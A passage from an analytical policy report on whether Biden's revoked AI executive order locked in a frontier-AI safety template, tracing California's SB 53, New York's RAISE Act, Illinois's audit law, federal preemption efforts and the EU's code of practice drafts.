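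This is lock-in only if the last premise holds, that some of these actors wanted something else, and that premise is the hardest to establish. Caroli and Mehta come closest to asserting lock-in, but their claim is narrower. They wrote that a "lock-in effect" may have followed California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Once California had settled on a final text, bills in New York and Massachusetts moved quickly in the same direction. What may have locked others in was therefore a state law passed after Biden's order was revoked, not the order itself.

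The compute threshold is the best candidate for the strong form. When Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators knew of an alternative in the EU, where the AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk. An early version of SB 53 included a weaker procedure that let the attorney general ask the legislature to cover smaller developers, but the final law left it out.

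The problem was known, and so was an alternative that looked attainable. But legislators may have dropped the procedure because they wanted a narrower law, in which case they got what they preferred. Keeping the threshold also commits a state to less than it might seem, because most of the laws and bills Caroli and Mehta studied provide for updating it.

### Independent reasons

An actor can also keep a policy because it still agrees with it. "Independent" here means that this agreement doesn't depend on the switching cost. States, companies and European officials could persuade one another, and often did, without any of them being afraid to drop the policy.

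The best evidence for this explanation comes from California. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that governments require developers to publish information about their systems, drawing largely on lessons from other industries. Tobacco companies had confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while funding public campaigns to cast doubt on them. ExxonMobil's researchers had modeled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. If companies know the most about their products' risks and have reasons to keep quiet, a government might require disclosure and independent checks even if Biden had never signed an order.

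They also listed evidence that had accumulated since Newsom vetoed SB 1047. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out the need for them. They didn't endorse any particular bill, but a legislator who accepted this evidence had a good reason to want safety frameworks and risk assessments.

The revocation may have given states a reason to act. In a signing statement quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom justified California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise observed that Washington had largely declined to act, which gave California great influence over national policy. If they are right, Trump's withdrawal helped spread the template by leaving a gap that states filled.

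The European Union enacted the AI Act in June 2024, seven months before the revocation, so keeping its rules required no new decision. This case is hard to classify because it depends on what the people with the power to change the law wanted afterwards. Lawmakers who passed the Act because they believed in it were not locked in, but officials who later regretted it could be, since repealing a law takes time and votes.

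In *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, Nonnecke argued that many provisions of the July 2025 plan reflected an emerging bipartisan consensus. She was writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that supports AI regulation. On her reading, Trump's advisers kept federal model testing because they too thought it was worth doing.

Nonnecke had also reviewed a draft of the California report, which fits "coevolution", Caroli and Mehta's main explanation for why the various rules look alike. The same academics, companies and advocacy groups took part in drafting in several places at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's code of practice for AI models. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of another. If a small group of people carried the same ideas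 from place to place, similar laws are poor evidence that anyone found a disadvantage in being different.

### Real departure

Another possibility is that the template mostly did not survive. On this view, the US federal government abandoned it with little difficulty, other governments kept only the parts that required little of anyone, and their continued use of the familiar vocabulary makes it hard to see how much they gave up.

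Agencies had already completed much of the order's work on recommendations and reports when it was revoked, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in January 2025. The revocation therefore disrupted only what remained, such as the unfinished reporting rule. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden White House official, predicted to IAPP that the reversal would embolden companies to pause the adoption of safety measures and perhaps to resist working with safety institutes abroad. He called what followed a "live experiment" in whether the industry could adopt good practices voluntarily, as it had long argued. His prediction is especially useful because he made it before anyone knew the outcome.

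The next premise is that the surviving rules require little. Caroli and Mehta described the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" on which stakeholders could agree. As bills advanced, legislators tended to replace substantive duties with disclosure. California dropped a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, and New York removed a ban on releasing models that posed too high a risk. The Carnegie Endowment noted that companies could fill in SB 53's requirements themselves as best practice developed. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites the California report's warning that transparency alone is insufficient. Companies can easily comply with a law that mainly tells them to publish what they already publish, so their compliance is weak evidence of how strongly any constraint binds them.

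Washington's return in 2026 can be read the same way. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government early access to their most powerful models. In CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Mehta and Lauryn Williams pointed out that access was voluntary and that the White House had cut the access period from 90 days in a leaked draft to 30. They concluded that the alarm that spring had done "very little to change the overall approach". By October, AI founders were celebrating a White House that still wanted the industry to police itself, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026).

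This explanation fits Washington better than the states. Shutdown powers and bans on release came from SB 1047 and early drafts of New York's bill. Biden's order contained neither, so dropping them did not depart from the template. SB 53 went further than the order in one respect, by making a published safety framework compulsory. Illinois went further still in July 2026, when it became the first state to require independent safety audits.

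### Events

The last explanation is that federal testing returned because of what AI models could do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government faced with such a model would want to test it before criminals or foreign states could use it, even if nobody had ever written a template. Template lock-in is therefore not needed to explain the return of federal testing.

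The timing fits, because within weeks the White House was discussing whether to approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, an idea that Trump's advisers would have had little interest in during 2025. Mehta and Williams wrote that the June order "has its roots in Anthropic's Mythos", and CFR's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* also linked it to growing concern about such models. Analysts disagree about how much changed. German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) saw a small but meaningful shift, because the White House now accepted that government had a role in security.

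Some observers thought Washington was learning the value of what it had discarded. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), accused the administration of dismantling useful structures and then hurriedly building worse ones. Constantin's *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (2026) reported that some AI executives who had backed deregulation came to see Trump's improvised controls as worse than anything Biden had proposed. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, blamed earlier dismissiveness about the risks. In remarks reported in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), he said officials had done no preparation and hired none of the experts they now needed.

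These complaints describe a drawback of leaving, but not lock-in, because a drawback that officials discover a year after leaving can't have deterred them. It could still make the next administration more reluctant to leave.

Events explain the timing of Washington's action better than its content. In Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Will LaRivee argued that Mythos had helped spur the administration to act, but that the order arguably formalized work already under way. In the same collection, Tess deBlanc-Knowles noted that the order set up a separate process for testing cyber capabilities, alongside the national security testing that CAISI had led. Washington therefore reused part of the existing system and added a new testing process to it.

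### Where the predictions differ

All four explanations allow for some survival, so only the details can distinguish them. The last column gives the crux for each actor, the question whose answer would best distinguish the explanations.

| Actor | Lock-in | Independent reasons | Real departure | Events | Crux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Legislators reuse the order's text even where they would prefer something else | Legislators give their own reasons and change what they think they can improve | Legislators pass laws that require little beyond existing practice | Legislators pass or strengthen laws soon after new dangers appear | Did legislators keep a provision that they wanted to replace? |
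| European Union | Officials want looser rules for frontier models, but the cost of changing them is too high | Officials keep the rules because they still support them | Officials weaken or stop enforcing the rules after Washington leaves | Officials tighten the rules or their enforcement after new dangers appear | Did those with the power to loosen the rules want to, and what stopped them? |
| Developers | Companies keep commitments they would rather drop | Companies keep practices they find useful, even where no law requires them | Companies keep the documents but weaken the promises in them | Companies add safeguards when their models become more dangerous | What did companies do with commitments they could drop for free? |
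| Washington | Officials return to the old institute and methods because replacing them would cost more | Officials support testing throughout, with or without a crisis | Officials restore no binding duties | Officials act soon after a new capability appears and concentrate on that danger | Did support for testing come before Mythos, and how much did Mythos change? |

Distinguishing lock-in from independent reasons always depends on knowing what an actor wanted, which is hard to observe. Failed attempts to leave are good evidence for lock-in, especially if those who backed down said leaving was too difficult. Evidence for independent reasons can come from commitments that no law or contract protects. A company can easily drop these, so if it keeps them, it probably values them, although it may also fear for its reputation.

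The real departure explanation predicts that laws and policies, whatever their titles, require developers to do little they weren't already doing. Counting how many states or companies have adopted a safety framework is a poor test of this, because the same count could reflect demanding rules or empty ones.

Timing matters most in the case of Washington, where the administration had kept the testing agreements and asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models nine months before Mythos. That counts against events as a complete explanation. But the talk of licensing and the June order came only after Mythos, and steady support for testing can't easily explain that change of pace.

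### Which explanations can hold together

Lock-in and independent reasons are mutually exclusive explanations only for the same actor, element and moment. A developer might test whether its models help people make biological weapons because its staff fear those weapons, yet publish a safety framework only because California requires it. The explanation can also change over time. New York could adopt California's approach because its legislators like it, then keep it years later, when they no longer do, because changing it would disrupt too many other arrangements.

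Real departure and lock-in can likewise both be true of Washington, because the template has five elements and each explanation could fit different ones. Officials could drop mandatory reporting with almost no difficulty and still find it hard to rebuild a testing team once they had lost it. Real departure by Washington is also compatible with the states having independent reasons to act. If Newsom's account of his motives is right, it may even have strengthened those reasons.

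The explanation based on events can be combined with any of the other three. Mehta and Williams combine it with real departure, since they think Mythos prompted the June order and that the order changed little. New dangers can also give an actor its own reasons to act, as the evidence on virology and weapons did in California, or lead officials under pressure to reuse whatever text and institutions they already have.

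That last combination is the easiest to mistake for lock-in. A legislative drafter who copies the 10^26 threshold for convenience, to save a week's work, could pick another number without much harm. The drafter is locked in only if the state wanted a different threshold and gave it up because developers would have had to run two compliance systems.

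## State laws and the federal attempts to override them

California legislators put the 10^26 threshold into a bill in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. Over the next two years, California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE), and Illinois (SB 315) turned most of the template into law. Congress considered overriding such laws, and then the White House ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Legislators heavily rewrote the California and New York bills before finishing them, and the successive drafts show where most provisions came from and what their supporters gave up.

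### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed that April already covered both model developers and companies that supply computing power, and it set up a state body to oversee them. The final version applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train.

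SB 1047 would have required developers of the models it covered to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, assess before release whether it could cause critical harm, and hire an outside auditor (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk, which resembled the promise companies had made in Seoul in May 2024. A new Board of Frontier Models would have updated the threshold and issued standards for auditors.

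Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest models, but wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He wanted any such approach to rest on evidence, and cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example. He then commissioned an expert report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The work that led to SB 53 therefore began before Trump won the election.

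### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers. The state Senate passed it 37 to 0 in that form. The experts published their report on 17 June 2025, and three weeks later Wiener rewrote the bill to require developers to publish safety protocols and risk assessments.

An Assembly committee strengthened the new draft in July, and legislators cut it back in early September. The table compares the law with the July draft, including the changes proposed in the committee's July analysis.

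| Subject | Draft of July 2025 | Law of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $100 million in annual revenue | All developers above 10^26 operations, but the main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue |
| Changing the definition | The attorney general could do it by regulation | The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |
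| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None, but developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| Risks from models used only inside the company | Developers publish their assessments | Developers send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
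| Stolen or altered model weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable if someone is hurt or killed |

Almost every change narrowed the law. The committee explained that legislators had made the changes to address opponents' concerns. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry bodies, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. Three more business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, would drop their opposition only if legislators amended the bill. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records the Senate's final vote on 13 September as 29 to 8, much closer than the vote on the version without transparency duties. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025).

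Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company identifies and addresses dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. A developer above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses.

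According to the committee, the law "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for how good a framework must be. But a company that publishes a framework must comply with it and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. Before 2026, a developer could have abandoned its own framework without breaking any law written to enforce such frameworks.

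### New York adopts California's definitions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Wiener had rewritten SB 53. That version of the act was stricter than the law New York eventually adopted. The Carnegie Endowment reported in July 2025 that the bill would bar the release of models that posed certain risks. An early version covered models that met both of SB 1047's tests and added a second tier for "distilled" models, which developers train on the output of a larger model. Caroli and Mehta's CSIS study suggests that legislators had the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in mind.

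Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's RAISE Act with a proposal that was nearly a verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to City & State New York (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if she could not replace its whole text with California's. The two sides settled through a New York practice that lets governors sign a bill on the condition that legislators later pass agreed changes. Hochul signed the original on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

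When Hochul first signed the bill, she complained in a memorandum that it imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). City & State New York describes her proposal as a significant weakening of the bill that legislators at first refused to accept, and notes that powerful AI developers had already won changes to the California text she was copying.

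The amended RAISE Act also adopted the parts of California's text that were broader than New York's. Caroli and Mehta found that the number of deaths that defines a catastrophe fell from 100 to 50, as it had in SB 53, and that the final amendment added the risk of losing control of a model. Hochul would have had little reason to accept these changes if she had only wanted a weaker law. The simplest explanation is that she valued having the same definitions as California, whether they broadened or narrowed the law.

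That looks like Arthur's increasing returns. A developer that has worked out whether California's law applies to it, and which risks it must assess, can reuse most of that work in New York only if the definitions match. The RAISE Act amendment replaced New York's own test for which large developers face extra duties with one based on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* predicts that the amendment will make compliance easier for companies subject to both laws.

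New York's legislators kept some of their own provisions. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, while California allows 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, best known for supervising banks and insurers, will administer the law, and the department has broad power to write rules. So the pressure to conform affected the definitions and the general design, but New York could still require more of developers than California did.

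New York's legislators came closer to lock-in than anyone else in the state record, because they passed one arrangement and had to accept another. But the obstacle was Governor Hochul's veto power. Whether Hochul was locked in depends on what she would have wanted if California had never acted, which is unclear from her memorandum. And she was attracted to California's SB 53, not Biden's order.

### Illinois adds an audit

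Illinois's law, SB 315, passed the most easily of the three. The vote was 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the law as substantially modeled on those of California and New York. The law covers the same developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), they must publish a framework, review it at least annually, and issue a report on catastrophic risks with each new model.

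Illinois added an annual independent audit. From 1 January 2028, auditors with expertise in frontier models and no financial conflicts of interest must assess a developer's internal controls and check whether it substantially complies with the law. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

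SB 1047 had already required audits, the July draft of SB 53 had scheduled them for 2030, and New York had considered them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal in New York to months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. It also reports that technology companies lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but that Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

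Illinois legislators passed the bill in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, so new dangers may have helped it pass. The timing is only suggestive, because legislators in California and New York had proposed the same kind of audit before Mythos existed. A change in the opposition, rather than greater alarm, may explain why the Illinois bill passed.

### How much of the template the laws contain

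All three states adopted the safety framework and a size threshold. None of them created a government body that tests models.

| Element | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, with yearly outside audits from 2028 |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks before release | Developers use their own methods and publish a summary by the time of release | Similar to California | Similar to California |
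| Size or capability test | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same revenue line and broadly the same definitions |
| Reporting to government | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Incidents on California's schedule; audit reports |
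| Government body that tests models | No | No; an office supervises compliance | No; private auditors check compliance |

Biden's order called for developers to report to the Commerce Department whether or not anything had gone wrong, but the state laws mostly require reports of accidents. This departs from the template, although developers still report to a government office. The exception is California's requirement for summaries of the risks from a company's internal use of its models. A developer must send these every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, so the state can learn about a danger before the public has access to the model.

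The laws also reach few developers. Caroli and Mehta cite Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the computing power used to train notable models. In May 2026 it was tracking three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The real number above 10^26 is probably higher, because leading developers seldom disclose how much computing power they use. Still, the choice of threshold matters a good deal, since a threshold of 10^25 would cover about eighteen of the tracked models instead of three.

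### Where the provisions came from

The 10^26 threshold is the clearest case of copying from Biden's order. SB 53 covers models trained using computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is exactly the order's wording. Two drafters might independently choose the same round number, but they are unlikely to also choose the same unusual phrase.

But Wiener took the threshold for his 2025 bill from SB 1047, not from the order. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that his first draft, in July 2025, used the compute threshold alone, without SB 1047's dollar figure. The Assembly committee named SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert report as the bill's inspirations, but not the order. So California borrowed the number from Washington in 2024, when the federal rule was in force and matching it made obvious sense.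 After that, the number passed from one state bill to another.

The threshold did not come from the expert report either. Bommasani and colleagues warned that no single threshold would be adequate. They pointed to the EU's more flexible approach, in which regulators can also consider evidence such as a model's capabilities or its number of users. They also recommended that legislators make it possible to replace the measure, not just update the figure.

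The July draft bears on whether California's legislators kept a provision they wanted to replace. It would have let the attorney general write a new definition by 2027, with instructions to consider whether developers could know in advance if the law would cover them, how simple the test was, and whether outsiders could verify it. Those are good reasons to use computing power, which a developer can plan and count before a model exists, but they aren't reasons to choose 10^26 over any other number.

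Legislators then gave up this power, and with it some flexibility over the threshold, to win support from the bill's opponents, who would have gained from a narrow and predictable law. They settled for yearly advice from the Department of Technology. Nobody in the debate seems to have argued that a different number would be too disruptive. No American law yet used the figure in early 2025, so choosing another would not have disrupted any existing law.

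The duty to publish a safety framework came from company practice, which SB 53 follows closely. Developers must explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the law accepts the risk summaries they already publish in system cards, the documents released with new models. Anthropic also published a proposal for a transparency law while legislators were working on the main bills, and Caroli and Mehta note that the company wrote it to inform that debate.

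Even the document's name moved closer to industry usage. SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the July draft of SB 53 called it a "safety and security protocol". The September version of SB 53 called it a "frontier AI framework", the name Meta had given its own document that February.

Other parts of SB 53 came from elsewhere. The expert report recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the same office that developers do. The enacted text, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), has a definition of an AI model that closely follows one adopted in 2023 by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The $500 million revenue threshold was California's own. The decision to include loss of control among the catastrophic risks was also California's, if Caroli and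 Mehta are right that SB 53 was the first of the state bills to do so. Biden's order had named that risk too, but by 2025 it was also common in company policies and appeared in the expert report.

After September 2025, states mostly copied one another. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the three laws as "what appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", in which California supplied the transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audits. Caroli and Mehta also found that legislators in different states had coordinated. If so, the laws are similar partly because people wanted that outcome and planned for it.

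The states added duties to California's text fairly freely but gave up their own definitions where they had them. A developer can still use its existing paperwork if a state adds an audit or shortens a deadline, but a different test for who is covered might force it to start again. Compatibility with California's law therefore seems to have mattered mostly for the scope of the other states' laws, and only after California's law had passed.

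### The moratorium

While the states were drafting AI laws, Republicans in Congress tried to stop them by including a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer, of the free-market R Street Institute, told a congressional committee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country, and that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation".

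Thierer complains both that developers face a patchwork of different state rules and that California and New York effectively set the rules for everyone. These complaints are in tension, because rules set by two states for everyone would be closer to a national standard, though one that voters in other states had no part in choosing. For frontier models, the second complaint has turned out to be more accurate. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes "a de facto national framework" emerging from state capitals.

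The Senate voted almost unanimously on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. New York's legislators had passed the RAISE Act in June despite the threat of a moratorium, which Congress was still debating. Wiener expanded SB 53 a week after the Senate vote, although his timing could equally have been a response to the expert report published in June. Legislators from both parties introduced frontier safety bills; the Carnegie Endowment noted one by Sarah Lightner, a Republican in Michigan.

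Congressional leaders tried again late in the year through the annual defense bill, and failed. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus*, counts these as two failed attempts to override state law through legislation. Congress took up the question again in 2026, with drafts that would pair preemption with federal rules.

### The December order and its task force

With Congress unwilling to override state AI laws, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and raised the prospect of withholding federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify such laws and refer them to the task force. The attorney general announced the task force to Department of Justice staff in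 a memo of 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), which repeated the order's complaint about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes".

An executive order cannot override a state law by itself. Only Congress or a court can do that, and a court must find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* calls the available legal theories powerful in the abstract but "fragile or untested in application". One theory is that AI output is speech, so a state violates the First Amendment when it dictates what models may produce. The law firm thought the task force was considering this argument against SB 53 and Colorado's AI Act, which requires companies to prevent discrimination by automated systems.

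The argument fits Colorado's law better than SB 53, which requires companies to publish information about how they manage risks and does not regulate the content of a model's output. The government would have to challenge SB 53 for compelling disclosure, which many long-standing product safety and finance laws also do.

The White House seems to have hesitated over whether to target frontier safety laws. A draft of the order that leaked in November criticized SB 53, but the final version named only Colorado's law. Hayden reports, however, that when the White House released its recommendations for a federal AI law in March 2026, the administration defended them by pointing to "woke" state laws, including the RAISE Act.

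Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes this as apparently the first time since the December order that the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law. The department argued that Colorado was violating the Equal Protection Clause by compelling companies to discriminate by race and sex, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. Axios reported in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) that it asked whether the case was part of the task force's work and got no reply.

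None of that reasoning applies to a law about biological weapons or cyberattacks. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no federal suit against SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. One could still come soon, since the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January, and xAI sued Colorado twelve weeks before the state's law was due to start. The frontier laws have so far survived a federal order and a threat, but they have not been tested at trial.

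The lack of a challenge may be partly due to the content of the laws, which Caroli and Mehta argue are largely consistent with the aims of the administration's own Action Plan. The leading developers were also not obvious plaintiffs. Anthropic had backed SB 53, and neither it nor OpenAI had joined the campaign against the Illinois bill. In Colorado, by contrast, a company had already brought a case that the department could join.

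The states could not have known this in advance. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law after the task force had started work. Both states risked a lawsuit and the loss of federal funds. Illinois had no frontier safety law to abandon, so its legislators could have avoided the risk by doing nothing. Switching costs cannot explain why they passed a law, and can at most explain why they used California's wording.

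### Filling a federal gap

State officials say they acted because the federal government would not, a reason Newsom gave when he signed SB 53. If that is true, states adopted the template because they saw a need for it, and their laws resemble Biden's approach because both address the same problem.

The chronology supports a version of this argument, but not one in which the revocation started the push for state laws. Brookings' *Can California Fill the Federal Void on Frontier AI Regulation* was already discussing a "void" when SB 1047 was a new bill and Biden's order was in force. Newsom's veto message of September 2024 also referred to the absence of action by Congress. As the states saw it, the country lacked a federal statute, which no later president could revoke alone. It would have lacked one whoever won the 2024 election.

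Trump's revocation probably strengthened the case for SB 53. In his earlier veto message, Newsom could cite federal experts who were working on the evidence. A year later, the federal government had ended mandatory reporting and was trying to stop the states from regulating. It is hard to tell how many votes that changed. SB 53 might well have passed under a President Harris too, perhaps with stronger links to federal reporting.

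The laws contain some evidence that legislators meant to fill a gap. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident reports, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Davis Polk notes that New York's new office can do something similar. A legislature that wanted to keep control for its own sake would have little reason to offer this. The clauses also make it easier to replace part of the state system with a federal one, which is the opposite of lock-in. Wiener went further in February 2026 and recommended SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

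Support for the approach has also come from people with no stake in Biden's legacy. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the free-market American Enterprise Institute, called mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. California's officials have also gone beyond the template. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance" in November 2026, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. Officials who wanted to regulate less but found it too difficult to stop would be unlikely to bring such a suit.

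The lack of federal rules can explain why states legislated, but not why they chose 10^26 operations, 50 casualties or $500 million. The drafts suggest that these details came from an available number, a bargain with opponents in Sacramento, and other states' wish to match California. None of these explanations requires legislators to have been locked into the Biden administration's choices.

Lock-in could still develop around SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's early decisions to shape how the state manages AI risks "for years to come", such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks must be. The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the threshold are due by 1 January 2027. California will be locked in to its own threshold if the department proposes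 a better measure and legislators agree that it is better, but keep 10^26 because New York and Illinois now use it too.

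## The European Union's rules after the American retreat

The European Union already had a law on frontier models when Trump revoked Biden's order. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to developers of "general-purpose AI models" and puts extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. According to guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, a developer must notify the Commission of such a model, test it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

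The EU is a poor test of whether Biden's order locked anyone in, because the AI Act rests on the EU's own power to regulate its single market and never depended on the order. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed the order, and chose a threshold of 10^25 operations instead of copying the American one. The Act presumes that any model above this threshold poses systemic risk, although the developer can contest this.

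The EU case can still show, more narrowly, whether officials who already had most of the template in law would weaken it after the United States had abandoned it and was urging them to do the same. The Act's survival proves little, because changing it requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the member states. Decisions that officials could make without new legislation are better evidence, and in January 2025 they had a major one to make.

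### A code still in draft

The Act describes the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, as CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains. Independent experts appointed by the Commission published the first draft of the code on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Written comments on the second draft were due five days before Trump revoked the order. NQA's *EU*, a notice from a certification company, listed the third draft for mid-February, but it did not appear until March.

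The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) warned that unchanged text was not necessarily permanent, since the experts drafting it might not have got to it yet. The American retreat could most easily have weakened the EU's frontier rules at this stage, while the text was still open to change.

The core of the code survived from the first draft to the final version of July 2025. Both include a "Safety and Security Framework" and reports from developers on their models. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes its changes as mainly streamlining, clarifying and simplifying. The experts drafting the code then reduced that draft's sixteen safety and security commitments to ten in the final text, largely by merging them.

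Some changes were substantive. The first draft listed six risks for developers to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. The final list of risks that every developer must assess includes only the first four, though developers must still look for others, including threats to fundamental rights. The experts also replaced a separate commitment not to retaliate against whistleblowers with a mention of non-retaliation as one sign of a healthy risk culture.

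Dropping discrimination from the list brought the code closer to what American companies and CAISI test for. The experts dropped it in the March draft, after the new administration had made its views known, but European developers had also lobbied for a narrower code. The drafts alone can't show which influence mattered more.

### What the code took from the companies

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the final Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* for the Commission. Its design is close to that of the safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul. In both, a developer sorts each risk into tiers with matching safeguards. Much of the chapter's vocabulary, such as "model specification" and "helpful-only model" (a version without the usual safeguards), also comes from the companies and the researchers around them. The chapter even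 refers to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which Lutnick had left off CAISI's list of tasks a month earlier.

The table compares the chapter with the Seoul commitments and the White House commitments of 2023.

| Subject | Voluntary commitments, 2023–24 | Final chapter, July 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Each company sets its own | Each company still sets its own, but they must be measurable and include one that the model has not reached | Stricter |
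| Decision to go ahead | No development or deployment if risks stay above the threshold | Similar, with a safety margin for flawed tests and failed safeguards | Stricter |
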